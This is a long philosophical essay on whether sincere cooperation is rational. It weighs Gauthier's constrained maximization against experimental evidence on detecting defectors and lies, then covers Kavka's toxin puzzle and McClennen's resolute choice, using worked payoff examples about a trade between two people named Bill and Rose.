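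After hearing the players speak, the observers rated sharers 7 percentage points more likely to share than grabbers. If every estimate above one half counts as a prediction of sharing, they were right 52% of the time, which Belot and colleagues treat as no better than chance. The observers were also too trusting of the individuals they saw. They correctly estimated the show's overall rate of sharing at 43%, but their estimates for individual players averaged 52%.

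The players' statements predicted their choices better than the observers realised. Of the players who volunteered an explicit promise to share, 73% did so, compared with 28% of those who made no promise and 26% of those who promised because the presenter had asked them to. Yet a voluntary promise raised the observers' estimates by only about 5 points, and the observers could not tell which of these promises would be kept.

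Belot and colleagues think the observers did better with promises that the presenter had prompted, and suggest that a surprise question makes a lie harder to disguise. After such a promise, the average estimate rose from 43% to 53% for truthful players and fell from 56% to 52% for liars. But the observers had trusted the liars more before the promise, and afterward they trusted both groups about equally. The truthful group also accounts for only 35 of 1,672 predictions, so this is weak evidence that people can detect a lie, whether or not it was prepared.

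The wording of a promise may help people spot a defector. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) sorted contestants' statements on a high-stakes game show by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. "I will share" is both, while "I'll share if you do" is conditional and "you can trust me" only implies a promise. Players who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. The paper's explanation is that defectors dislike lying, so they prefer words they can later interpret as true. An explicit promise would then be the kind of signal Frank's theory requires, since making one is unpleasant only for someone who doesn't mean it.

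Research also finds that people are poor at detecting lies in general. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo covered 24,483 judges without special training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, accepting 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. People do no better when judging from faces alone. Rice University's *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks?* reports an experiment in which people earned money for guessing from photographs how others had behaved in trust games. They guessed with little accuracy and relied on stereotypes about gender, skin colour and attractiveness.

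### Whether these rates meet Gauthier's condition

With the cap payoffs, constrained maximization is advantageous only if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, which is more than 2 in any population. The table gives rough estimates of how often people trust cooperators and how often they trust defectors, which stand in for p and q respectively. The conversions are illustrations and do not come from the studies.

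| Evidence | Cooperators trusted | Defectors trusted | Ratio | Ratio must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation before an announced game | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Small talk before an unannounced game | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| True statements and lies | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Television players, observers' estimates | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Television players, trusting only those who volunteer a promise | 0.56 | 0.15 | 3.7 | 2 |

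The first row uses the pooled odds ratio of 2.19 and assumes that players trust half of the defectors. Changing that assumption does not help much. The ratio of p to q cannot exceed the odds ratio, and here it exceeds 2 only if players trust fewer than 8% of defectors and therefore fewer than 16% of cooperators. Sparks and colleagues found that players instead predicted cooperation too often.

Misplaced trust does less harm in the television game than in the cap trade. A player who shares with a grabber gets nothing, which is also what each player gets if both grab. The required ratio is therefore 2, however many constrained maximizers there are. The observers' estimates still fall far short of it.

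All these figures overstate the cooperators' prospects, because p in Gauthier's model is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise *each other*. If each independently trusts the other 69% of the time, both trust each other only 47% of the time, which is less often than they trust a defector.

Only the last row passes. About 33 of the 59 players who shared had volunteered a promise, compared with about 12 of the 79 who grabbed. Even if both parties have to volunteer a promise, the ratio is just above 2. But the rule works because the grabbers did not know anyone would use it. If they had known, they could have volunteered promises too, as every player did in the conversations Frank and his colleagues taped.

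The outlook for sincere cooperators is even worse when people can feign. Defectors in an announced game have a reason to pretend, so the rate at which people trust them estimates how often a disguise works. A disguise that costs nothing needs to work at most half as often as sincerity to do as well. In every row except the last, it works more than 70% as often. On this evidence, a self-interested person who meets a stranger once, and can pretend at no cost, does better by feigning.

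People may be better judges of disposition than these figures suggest, because the studies classify players by what they did, and a constrained maximizer who expects a partner to defect will also defect. Frank and his colleagues asked Cornell students who were not studying economics what they would do if they knew their partner's choice. About two thirds said they would cooperate with a cooperator, and 36 of 41 said they would defect against a defector, so many of them at least described themselves as constrained maximizers. Some of the defectors in the experiments were probably constrained maximizers who had misjudged their partners. An observer who predicted that one of them would cooperate was counted as wrong, despite having judged the person's disposition correctly.

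### Believing that one's intentions show

A player in Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* cooperates if he puts the chance α that his partner would notice a planned defection high enough. How high it must be depends on the stakes and on β, the chance he gives to the partner's cooperating in the first place. Let c be what cooperating costs a player and b the benefit it gives the other. If he cooperates, he expects βb − c. If he switches to defecting, he saves c but expects only (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is better when

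αβb > c.

In the cap trade, b is 2/3 and c is 1/3, so αβ must exceed 1/2. If Bill thinks that two partners in three will cooperate, he must believe his partner would notice a change of plan more than three times in four.

The measured rates are much lower. Among observers of the Dutch show, being a grabber reduced a player's chance of being trusted by about an eighth, from 0.56 to 0.49. After a conversation, on the assumption used in the table, defecting reduced it by just over a quarter. So anyone who cooperates for this reason is probably overestimating how much he reveals. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and others in which liars made the same mistake. They suggest that people form such beliefs in everyday life, where others do detect their plans, and carry them into anonymous games played over computers, where a partner cannot see them. This may help to explain why so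 many people do not feign cooperation, but it would not give someone who knew the real odds a reason to avoid feigning it.

### Friends, practised liars and organisations

Most of these judges had known the other person for 10 to 30 minutes. The few results on people who already knew each other are mixed. In one of the replications that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed, acquainted players predicted each other perfectly, but there were very few such players. In the first of their own studies, acquainted players were right 70% of the time, slightly below the rate expected by chance.

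Talking lets people judge each other, but it also changes what they do. *The possibility of co-operation*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a 1977 experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which players chose in secret. When the players could not talk, 73% defected. This fell to 65% when they could talk only about things other than the game, to 26% when they could discuss the game, and to 16% when they could also make promises. Conversation may therefore protect a trader more by leading some would-be defectors to cooperate than by exposing the rest.

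Small stakes are less of a problem than they may seem. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studies a game similar to the Dutch show's on *Golden Balls*, where stakes averaged over $20,000. Belot and colleagues found that players on the Dutch show were slightly more likely to share when the prize was larger. But a larger prize makes a disguise more worthwhile for any given chance of success, and even the television players had little time to prepare one.

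Most of the deceivers and judges in these studies were amateurs. In many experiments on lying, the deceivers lied because the experimenter told them to, so they may not have felt the guilt that would otherwise have shown. Belot and colleagues mention that trained judges, such as federal officers, do better. The values of p and q might be quite different when an experienced cheat faces an experienced investigator.

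In all of these experiments, one person judges another by appearance, manner or words. An organisation's partners can examine its documents and its conduct over several years, and the people who make its promises may not be those who later decide whether to keep them.

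## Kavka's toxin: intending what one will have no reason to do

Pretending worked so well in these experiments because most of the observers could barely tell a sincere promise from a false one. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) instead imagined a machine that reads intentions without error, so nobody can profit from a commitment without meaning it. He asked whether a rational person could mean it.

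Suppose a billionaire shows Bill a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay Bill a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, Bill intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and Bill is certain that it works. He does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and he is free to change his mind once he has it.

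Bill first thinks of intending tonight to drink the toxin, then changing his mind in the morning. But if that is his plan at midnight, he is planning not to drink, and the scanner will detect no intention to drink. At most, Kavka says, he intends to intend. Bill then considers really drinking it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will either have arrived or not, and drinking cannot change that. Once he sees this, he expects not to drink.

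He could give himself a separate reason to drink by promising to do so to someone who would never release him, or by arranging to forfeit all his assets to his least favourite political party, or be killed by a hitman, if he doesn't drink. These precommitments, outside arrangements that penalise or prevent backing out, would work, but the billionaire's contract forbids them. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to himself would help only if he were someone who never releases himself from such promises, and he isn't. He looks for evidence that earlier recipients of the offer got the money when and only when they drank, but finds that he is the first. As midnight approaches, he grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink the toxin. Kavka does not say how the night ends, but thinks that someone in this position will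 find it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to form the intention.

The first of Kavka's two conclusions is that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. If it were a command that people give themselves, Bill could give himself the command at midnight and collect the money. But he has no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so he cannot intend to drink it. His reasons for acting limit what he can intend, much as his evidence limits what he can believe.

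Kavka also concludes that reasons to intend can differ from reasons to act. People judge an intention both by the consequences of having it and by whether the intended act makes sense. Usually the two judgements agree, but the million dollars gives Bill a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, while he has no reason to drink it. He must therefore go without an intention that would benefit him, do something irrational, or stop believing something true, such as that he can be paid without drinking.

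A trade can put Bill in the same position. Suppose Rose will hand over her cap first, but only if she sees that he intends to hand over his afterwards. Once he has her cap, giving up his own only makes him worse off, like drinking the toxin. If Kavka is right, a straightforward maximizer facing a perfect judge of intentions cannot make this trade, even though he would gladly give up his cap to get hers.

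### Gauthier's argument for drinking

Gauthier thinks that Bill can win the money, and that he should then drink the toxin. His earlier work assessed dispositions, but *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) asks how a person should deliberate after making a commitment. He assumes that the person's aim is for his life to go as well as possible, and he judges ways of deliberating by how well they serve that aim, through both the acts they lead to and the acts they make possible. Someone who deliberates as a straightforward maximizer cannot sincerely assure Rose that he will hand over his cap, so he loses the trade.

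Requiring people to keep every commitment would be too strict. Gauthier imagines someone who promises to come to an unimportant meeting, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an interview that matters a great deal to his future. He should break the promise. But requiring people to keep only the commitments it was rational to make would be too lax. A buyer might offer $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. Since a lower offer would have been better for him, this rule would let him take the object and refuse to pay. Sellers who knew he reasoned this way would not deal with him, and he would lose purchases worth $100 to him.

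Gauthier therefore compares keeping the commitment with never having made one. He holds that it is rational to honour an assurance if, when the time comes, one expects to be better off for having given and honoured it than if one had given none. The buyer should pay, and the man with the interview should miss the meeting. Once Rose has handed over her cap, Bill should keep his promise even though breaking it would give him 1, because keeping it gives him 2/3 and he would have had only 1/3 without the promise. Likewise, the person offered a million dollars to intend to drink the toxin should drink it, because the money and a day's illness are better than neither. Since he can work this out before midnight, he can sincerely intend to drink.

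Bill would do better still if he formed the intention and then changed his mind. Gauthier accepts that this could happen, but not that Bill could plan it, because anyone who plans to change his mind does not have the intention.

Gauthier calls it "mad" not to be someone who would drink the toxin, and he offers a comparison to those who think it absurd to make oneself ill for nothing. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of intention if Bill spent the night tied to a couch, with a tube in his mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin. A million dollars would be worth both the miserable night and the day's illness. It must then be better to get the million simply by making up one's mind, without the miserable night.

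The comparison shows that Bill would gain by being that sort of person, which Kavka could accept. But a man tied to a couch has no decision left to make when the toxin arrives, while Bill can still choose and already has the money. The comparison gives him no reason to drink the toxin.

### Why the test favours assurances over threats

Someone who makes a threat, like someone who gives an assurance, commits himself to an act he would rather not perform when the time comes. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The one who lives further along it decides to stop contributing, because he knows his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The neighbour threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails, he can maintain the lane alone, as he would have done had he said nothing, or he can carry out the threat and have no usable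 lane. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so doing so would be irrational by Gauthier's test. He can see this in advance, so he cannot sincerely make the threat.

People have to honor an assurance after it has worked, so Bill already has Rose's cap when he has to hand over his own. But they have to carry out a threat only after it has failed, when they have no benefit to offset what they lose by carrying it out.

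Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence, but this argument led him to withdraw the defence, as MacIntosh (2013) explains in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. On Gauthier's 1984 theory, it is rational to form an intention if forming it has the best expected results, and rational to act on any intention that it was rational to form. A leader whose sincere threat failed to prevent a nuclear attack should therefore retaliate, even if his only aim was to minimise destruction. By 1994, Gauthier thought that a leader who retaliated would be disregarding what he had just learned from the attack, namely that making the threat had not been to his advantage. MacIntosh replies that refusing to threaten can also be disastrous, if an attack is almost certain without a threat and very unlikely with one.

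The newer test also rules out some promises that would benefit both sides. In another of Gauthier's examples, one person can help a second, who can then help in return. If they help each other, the second person has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and otherwise gets 0, and he learns which before his turn. If neither helps, he gets 5. He would like to promise to return the help whatever happens, since that is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, so under the test he should break it. He can therefore sincerely promise only to return the help if he is lucky. The first person gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he does not, so this promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her on average. She declines to help because she gets 9 by not helping.

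Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies. Someone who regularly makes such promises and always keeps them averages 6.4 instead of 5. After an unlucky case, he can still expect to be better off than if he had never had the policy. Similarly, a firm might retaliate against a rival's price cut at a loss, because its policy is worth more to it than the loss. But no policy could justify carrying out a threat if the loss exceeded everything the policy had gained or might yet gain. Gauthier calls such threats apocalyptic and holds that a rational agent cannot sincerely make them.

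### What Bill can still affect in the afternoon

Gauthier's test compares drinking the toxin with a life in which Bill never formed the intention to drink it, which is no longer possible by the afternoon. Bratman (1998), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, objects that people act from a particular point in time and control only what happens from then on. The money is already Bill's, and he can now affect only whether he spends the next day ill. Gauthier acknowledges that the test may refer to choices that are no longer open, but he thinks those choices still matter because people who ignore them when deliberating lose the chance to make useful commitments.

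Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman rejects the view that people should drop a plan whenever they would prefer to, because it cannot account for cases in which they should stick to their intentions against their current preferences. Someone who has resolved to stop after one drink may want a second when it is offered. Bratman proposes asking whether the person would later regret having kept to the plan. The drinker would probably be glad the next morning that he had stopped. Bill would regret drinking the toxin, since he would be ill and no richer for it. By the same standard, a purely self-interested Bill would regret handing over his cap once he had Rose's. Bratman's condition explains why it can be rational to resist temptation, but it does not help a straightforward maximizer make a sincere promise.

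In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy (2009) agrees with Gauthier that intending to drink the toxin, being paid and drinking it is a better course of action than turning down the money, but he denies that this makes the drinking rational. Gauthier calls the course rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative course. Levy argues that the drinking should be judged the same way, against its own alternative of not drinking. Drinking is irrational on that comparison, so he concludes that a rational course of action can contain an irrational act.

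Levy finds no argument in Gauthier's work for judging the act by the course of action instead. The closest thing to one is Gauthier's contrast between action and belief. A belief can be useful but false, because truth is a standard independent of usefulness. Gauthier holds that particular actions have no comparable standard, so a rational act is just one that the most useful way of deliberating would select. Levy thinks an act does have its own standard, namely how its outcome compares with those of the available alternatives. He adds that even if accepting Gauthier's principle would benefit Bill, that would not make it true. Levy has found an assumption that anyone who thinks it irrational to drink the toxin can reject, though he has not refuted Gauthier.

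MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's theory fails even on its own terms. Suppose Bill adopts whichever way of deliberating will make his life go best. Before Rose hands over her cap, the best way of deliberating is one that leads him to keep his promises. Afterwards, being ready to keep this promise can no longer benefit him, so the best way of deliberating is now one that leads him to keep his own cap. Rose can foresee the switch, so she will not trade. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Gauthier once replied, in correspondence, that someone whose commitments lapsed like this would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that the commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks this is also true of Gauthier's own agents as long as their desires don't change.

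MacIntosh therefore proposes changing one's desires. Before he makes the promise, Bill should come to care more about keeping it than about keeping his cap. He will then most want to hand over the cap, and he will have no reason to change his desires back. MacIntosh argues from the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear deterrence, but the argument also applies to the toxin, which Bill would have to come to want to drink. MacIntosh believes that a fully rational person's desires would adjust by themselves whenever this was advantageous, just as beliefs adjust to evidence. Anyone whose desires do not adjust would need something like hypnosis, which the billionaire forbids. If Bill acquires the new desire, he is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because he now prefers to cooperate.

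### Ted, who can win the money

Kavka's explanation of why Bill cannot form the intention may be wrong even if Gauthier's solution fails. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) describes Ted, who has no reason to drink the toxin but can intend to. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-lethal toxin that comes near him, whether or not he intends to. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it for a reason. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway and might as well intend to. He will have no reason to abandon the intention the next day, since abandoning it would not spare him the illness. So he forms the intention and gets the money.

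If the case is coherent, an intention need not be based on reasons for the act. Mele's own explanation is that people cannot intend to do what they are convinced they will not even try to do. Unlike Ted, most people who know they will have no reason to drink the toxin are convinced they will not try to.

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that Ted can win but explains this by his motives. On this view, people cannot intend an act if they believe they will have no motive that could explain their doing it. Ted expects to have such a motive, though nothing that would justify drinking. Rudy-Hiller also points out that people sometimes form an intention for the sake of having it. Someone might settle a choice now to stop thinking about it and get on with other work. Such a person also expects to carry out the intention, whereas Bill does not.

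If Mele is right, Bill cannot get the money because he expects not to drink the toxin. He could form the intention if he had good grounds to expect that he would drink, and a firm habit of carrying out his plans whatever the consequences might provide those grounds. Kavka allowed for something similar when he mentioned people who never release themselves from a promise to themselves. A settled cooperator may therefore be able to make a sincere commitment where a feigned cooperator, who expects to defect, cannot, even if Levy is right that drinking the toxin is irrational. This does not vindicate Gauthier's solution, which Mele later criticised in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996), along with McClennen's view that an agent can carry out a plan because he has adopted it.

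### A detector that makes mistakes

A perfect scanner detects any pretence, so the billionaire pays only people who sincerely intend to drink the toxin, including any he allows to precommit themselves. Gauthier similarly assumes that the person giving an assurance is a poor deceiver and the person receiving it is a good judge of sincerity. He grants that in other situations an insincere assurance may be more advantageous.

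Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, calculates the expected values of sincerely intending to drink and of only pretending to, when the detector can be wrong. Let M be the prize and T the monetary loss that would be as bad as the illness. Let a be the chance that the detector passes someone who truthfully says he intends to drink, and b the chance that it passes someone who says so falsely. A sincere person drinks whether or not he has passed, so he can expect aM − T. A pretender never drinks, so he can expect bM. In Wapner's example, the prize is $1,000,000, the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, and the detector passes 90% of truthful statements and 20% of lies. The expected value is then $800,000 for sincerity and $200,000 for pretending.

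Wapner nevertheless considers the model useless to a rational player. Intending to drink is the better option by the model's figures, but the player knows that he will not drink and so cannot form that intention. He can only lie and hope to pass.

For someone who *can* form it, the same figures show when pretending becomes the better bet. Sincerity is worth more as long as

a − b > T/M.

Sincerity is the better bet only if the detector passes sincere people more often than pretenders by a margin larger than the cost of following through, as a share of the prize. In Wapner's example the margin is 0.7 and the cost is 0.1. At that cost, if the detector is equally accurate with truths and lies, pretending is the better bet when its accuracy is below 55%. Wapner estimates that current lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time.

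Wapner's sincere person drinks the toxin even when the detector has wrongly failed him. Gauthier's agent would not, because he would know by then that he had not been paid, and drinking would leave him worse off than if he had made no commitment. Unless he has a wider policy of accepting such offers, he can sincerely intend only to drink if he is paid. If the billionaire accepts that intention, it is worth a(M − T), and sincerity is the better bet when

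a/b > M/(M − T).

The table gives the detector accuracy below which pretending pays better, assuming the detector is equally accurate with truths and lies. The calculations for an agent who follows through only if paid are an illustration and not from Wapner's paper.

| Cost of following through, as a share of the prize | Agent follows through in any case | Agent follows through only if paid |
|---|---|---|
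| 10% | 55% | 53% |
| 25% | 63% | 57% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% | 91% |

The cap trade in which Rose goes first belongs in the 50% row, since Bill gives up a cap worth 1/3 to get one worth 2/3. He gives his up only if he has received hers. Sincerity is worthwhile for Bill only if Rose judges him correctly at least two times in three.

People may detect insincerity well enough to make sincerity the better choice when a promise is less burdensome to keep. Rough estimates from the experiments suggest that people who had talked before an announced game trusted about 69% of cooperators and 50% of defectors. At those rates, an agent who follows through only if paid does better to be sincere when the burden of keeping the promise is less than about 28% of the reward. People believe about 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, and those rates lower the limit to about 13%. Above these limits,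 a self-interested person does better to pretend, provided that pretending is no burden and that he is no easier to see through than the people in the studies.

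## Hume's farmers and McClennen's resolute choice

The trade in which Rose has to go first is an old problem. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume describes two farmers, one of whom tells the other, "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow." Both would gain by helping with each other's harvest. But neither has any affection for the other, and the speaker expects that if he helps today, he will get nothing back tomorrow. So he leaves his neighbour to work alone, his neighbour does the same, and both lose their harvests.

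Hume thought it useless to try to cure people of selfishness, so he wanted to redirect it through promises. A farmer who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails, so keeping his word becomes the selfish thing to do. Whether he means it hardly matters, because Hume holds that a man who secretly intends to break his word is just as bound by it.

Gauthier retells the story without the penalty. The farmer who gets help first plans to sell his farm after the harvest and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet any of his neighbours again. They know this too.

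Suppose Bill is the one leaving for Florida, and his corn is ripe today while Rose's will be ripe tomorrow. Each gains 5 from being helped and loses 2 by helping. If neither helps, both get 0. If they help each other, both get 3. If Rose helps Bill and he doesn't help her in return, he gets 5 and she loses 2.

### Five ways for Bill to choose

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz distinguished myopic from sophisticated planning by people whose preferences change over time. The philosopher Edward McClennen later added resolute choice. Precommitment is a form of sophisticated choice, but if it is counted separately, feigning is a fifth option for Bill.

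A myopic chooser makes plans without considering what he will want when the time comes. Myopic Bill sincerely means to help Rose tomorrow, because 3 is better than 0. Once his corn is in, he notices that he can get 5 by staying at home, so he does. If Rose can read only the intention he has today, she finds it genuine and helps him. If she can also foresee that he will drop it, she doesn't help, and he gets 0. Myopia usually hurts the myopic person, who plans to save for retirement and never does, but when Rose helps Bill, his myopia hurts her instead.

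A sophisticated chooser first predicts what he will want to do later, and plans only what he will then be willing to carry out. If Bill is sophisticated, he foresees that he will stay at home tomorrow, so he cannot sincerely promise to help. Rose foresees this too, so she does not come, and Bill gets 0.

He can do better by precommitting. Suppose he leaves a deposit with a third party, who will keep it if he fails to help Rose. The deposit has to be worth more than the 2 he would save by staying at home. He then helps Rose and recovers the deposit. If the arrangement costs him 1, he ends up with 2.

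A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it. Resolute Bill decides on mutual help and goes to Rose's field the next day, although no bond forces him to, and he gets 3.

Finally, Bill can pretend to be resolute. He gets 5 if Rose believes him and 0 if she finds him out before she helps. If the chance of her finding him out is d, he can expect 5(1 − d), which is less than 3 when d is more than 40%.

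| How Bill chooses | What he does | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Means to help, then changes his mind | 5, or 0 if Rose foresees the change |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that he will not help, so makes no deal | 0 |
| Precommitted | Posts a bond and helps | 2 |
| Resolute | Helps because he planned to | 3 |
| Feigning | Pretends to be resolute and stays at home | 5, or 0 if Rose finds him out |

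The 40% threshold assumes that Rose always believes resolute Bill. If she sometimes doubts him, his expected payoff is 3 times the chance that she believes him when he is sincere. The rates of trust estimated earlier for people who had talked before a game were 69% for cooperators and 50% for defectors. At those rates, resolute Bill would expect 2.07 and feigning Bill 2.50. With a bond, Bill would get 2 for certain, because Rose would not have to judge his character. Being resolute saves the price of the bond, but at these payoffs it is better than using a bond only if Rose believes a sincere promise more than two-thirds of the time.

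### Separability

Sophisticated Bill loses the deal because of what he expects himself to do tomorrow. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, traces this expectation to a principle called separability, which requires an agent at any point in a plan to choose as it would if it were meeting the remaining options for the first time. Suppose another man faces Bill's choice tomorrow, but has made no plan and has no history with Rose. His corn is already in, and he can help her or stay at home, with the same consequences from then on as for Bill. Separability requires Bill to choose as this man would.

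An agent who accepts separability can still care about the distant future. He sets aside only the past, including his own earlier decisions. He can work out a plan backwards by settling what he would do at the last choice, treating that as fixed, and moving to the choice before. Reasoning this way, Rose concludes that Bill would stay at home tomorrow and therefore stays at home today.

Some defenders of separability argue that a past plan cannot directly affect a later choice, so whatever moves Bill tomorrow must be a preference he has then. McClennen replies that Bill may then have a preference for doing what he planned. Others, such as the economist Peter Hammond, regard separability as a matter of consistency, since the options are the same however the agent came to face them. McClennen thinks this view rests on intuition, and that after 40 years of debate many people plainly have the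 opposite intuition.

A defender of separability might argue instead that people who violate it end up worse off. Decision theorists argue against myopia in this way, by describing traders who could lead a myopic person through a series of attractive exchanges that leaves him poorer. But in Bill's case, the person who *respects* separability ends up worse off. He gets 0, or 2 if he can buy a bond. Besides its price, a bond takes away some of his freedom, and he may be unable to get out of it if something unforeseen happens, just as Odysseus could not have freed himself from the mast if his crew had mutinied.

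McClennen's main argument is that theorists already accept the reasoning he needs. They tell myopic people to become sophisticated because sophisticated people do better by their own standards. Resolute people do better still, so by the same reasoning, sophisticated people should become resolute. He limits this claim to problems like Bill's, in which only the agent's way of choosing keeps him from a better outcome.

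Gauthier rejects the possible reply that 0 is the best a rational person in Bill's position can do, just as a farmer with a bad back can only harvest so much. He argues that a bad back makes some acts impossible, but a rational person chooses among the acts that are possible, and helping Rose is one of them.

McClennen first developed resolute choice for a narrower purpose. In *Connections*, a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he describes it as a solution for agents who cannot plan consistently because they do not evaluate their options in the way standard expected-utility theory requires. His 1988 paper applied it to Gauthier's problem of compliance, and the 1993 article and *Pragmatic Rationality and Rules* (1997) extended it to the rules by which people live together.

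McClennen also applies resolute choice to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the parties choose at the same time. He assumes that both are fully rational and know this about each other. If rationality recommends cooperation, each can then count on the other to cooperate. This is a demanding assumption, and McClennen acknowledges that in real life people often cannot be sure whom they are dealing with.

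### Whether a resolute agent acts against his preferences

Andreou observes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) that commitment can seem either redundant or irrational. If Bill prefers to help Rose tomorrow, he needs no commitment, and if he prefers to stay at home, helping her seems irrational.

Gauthier's constrained maximizer fits the second description. He sees that defecting would be better for him and holds back. In his 1988 paper, McClennen says that his own agent never acts against the preferences he has at the time of choice, so "constrained maximizer" is perhaps a misleading name for him. McClennen distinguishes preferences among outcomes from preferences among acts. Resolute Bill ranks 5 above 3 when he compares the outcomes apart from any plan, but when he is halfway through a plan he had good reason to adopt, he would rather help. Most theorists regard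 it as a mistake for preferences to vary with context in this way, but McClennen thinks it is sometimes useful and therefore rational.

McClennen says that resolute people behave as if they valued following through, but that they do so because they understand what they gain by it. If Bill simply enjoyed carrying out plans, his payoffs would be different and he would have had no dilemma in the first place. McClennen agrees that such a taste would prove nothing. MacIntosh's solution, unlike McClennen's, requires Bill to acquire a new desire to keep his promise.

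Gauthier and McClennen differ on what it means when Bill is tempted. For Gauthier, a constrained maximizer may feel the pull of the better outcome and resist it. McClennen thinks that a fully rational Bill would have nothing to resist. *Pragmatic Rationality and Rules*, as quoted in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, calls weakness of will a "sign of imperfect rationality". Andreou is closer to Gauthier, since she defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's current preferences. Bratman's recent work falls between the two views. According to *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007; revised by Andreou in May 2025), he now suggests that when rationality requires someone to stick to a plan, it may also put pressure on him to change any preference that conflicts with the plan.

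Gauthier and McClennen also disagree about threats. By 1994 Gauthier held that it is irrational to carry out a threat that has failed, unless doing so belongs to a policy that is worthwhile overall. McClennen argues that resolute choice supports a policy of carrying out threats even after they have failed, because threats are more likely to work when the person making them is known to be ready to carry them out.

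### Whether doing better proves a way of choosing rational

McClennen's case rests on the fact that resolute people do better. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), objects that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational. Someone who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a one-in-ten chance of $100 has not chosen badly just because she wins nothing, and winning a foolish bet does not make it rational. McClennen can reply that gambles should be judged by their expected success, so Verbeek concentrates on choices over time in which the outcomes are certain.

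Verbeek begins with an argument by the philosopher David Velleman. Velleman holds that the question of which way of choosing is correct is a question about what to believe, to be settled by evidence and argument. Anyone who settles it by asking which way brings the most benefit is already relying on a standard for choosing, which is what is in dispute. Verbeek shares Velleman's intuition but does not think the argument is decisive, because a pragmatist like McClennen can deny that accepting a way of choosing is a matter of truth at all.

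Verbeek puts more weight on a comparison with belief. Methods of inquiry aim at truth, but a good one sometimes leads to a false belief and a bad one to a true belief. He thinks ways of choosing are related to success in the same way. But he also thinks a person should stop choosing in a certain way once she realises that it leads to failure. This requirement is weaker than McClennen's, but it is still a problem for sophisticated Bill, who knows before he starts that he will get 0.

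Verbeek also describes three people who have similar patterns of preference but ought to plan differently. Each would choose A from A, B and C, but would prefer C to A once B was no longer available.

The first wants to minimise her greatest possible regret. She chooses among three gambles, and what each pays depends on which of three events occurs. A pays $5, $2 or $10, B pays $10, $5 or $1, and C pays $0, $10 or $4. With all three available, the greatest possible regret is $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so she prefers A. If she passes up B and then compares only A and C, the greatest regret is $8 for A and $6 for C, so she prefers C. But she could still regret passing up B, so by her own standard she should keep it in the comparison and stick to A, which makes her resolute.

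The second person would like to try an addictive drug once and then stop. He would be wise to expect that he won't stop and to leave the drug alone, which is the sophisticated choice. The third is a boy who dislikes girls and sees that slightly older boys do not. He could enrol in an all-male boarding school to keep his preferences from changing too. Verbeek thinks he should do nothing and let them change, so in this case even the myopic choice is best.

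These examples count against recommending resoluteness in every case, but McClennen does not recommend that. He sets aside cases like the drug, where a craving may overpower the will, and applies his argument to people who could carry out their plan and are merely inclined to rethink it. Bill is not addicted to staying at home, and his ranking of the outcomes does not change overnight, so Verbeek's examples do not show what Bill should do.

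It may not matter to Bill whether success proves that resolute choice is rational. If Rose believes him, he gets 3 whatever philosophers think of his reasoning. It matters only if he thinks that helping would be irrational, because he may then be unable to sincerely promise to help.

Uzan-Milofsky (2009), in *Shall We Be Resolute?*, goes further than Verbeek, arguing that the form of rationality Gauthier and McClennen propose is inferior to the standard one and not viable on its own. A resolute farmer does seem to need some standard reasoning as well. McClennen's agents cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate, so they still have to predict what less reliable neighbours will do and protect themselves.

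### Whether Bill has a reason to help the next day

The advantages of being resolute give Bill a reason to become resolute today. But it is hard to see why they should still count tomorrow, when Rose has done her work and he has only to choose between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 5.

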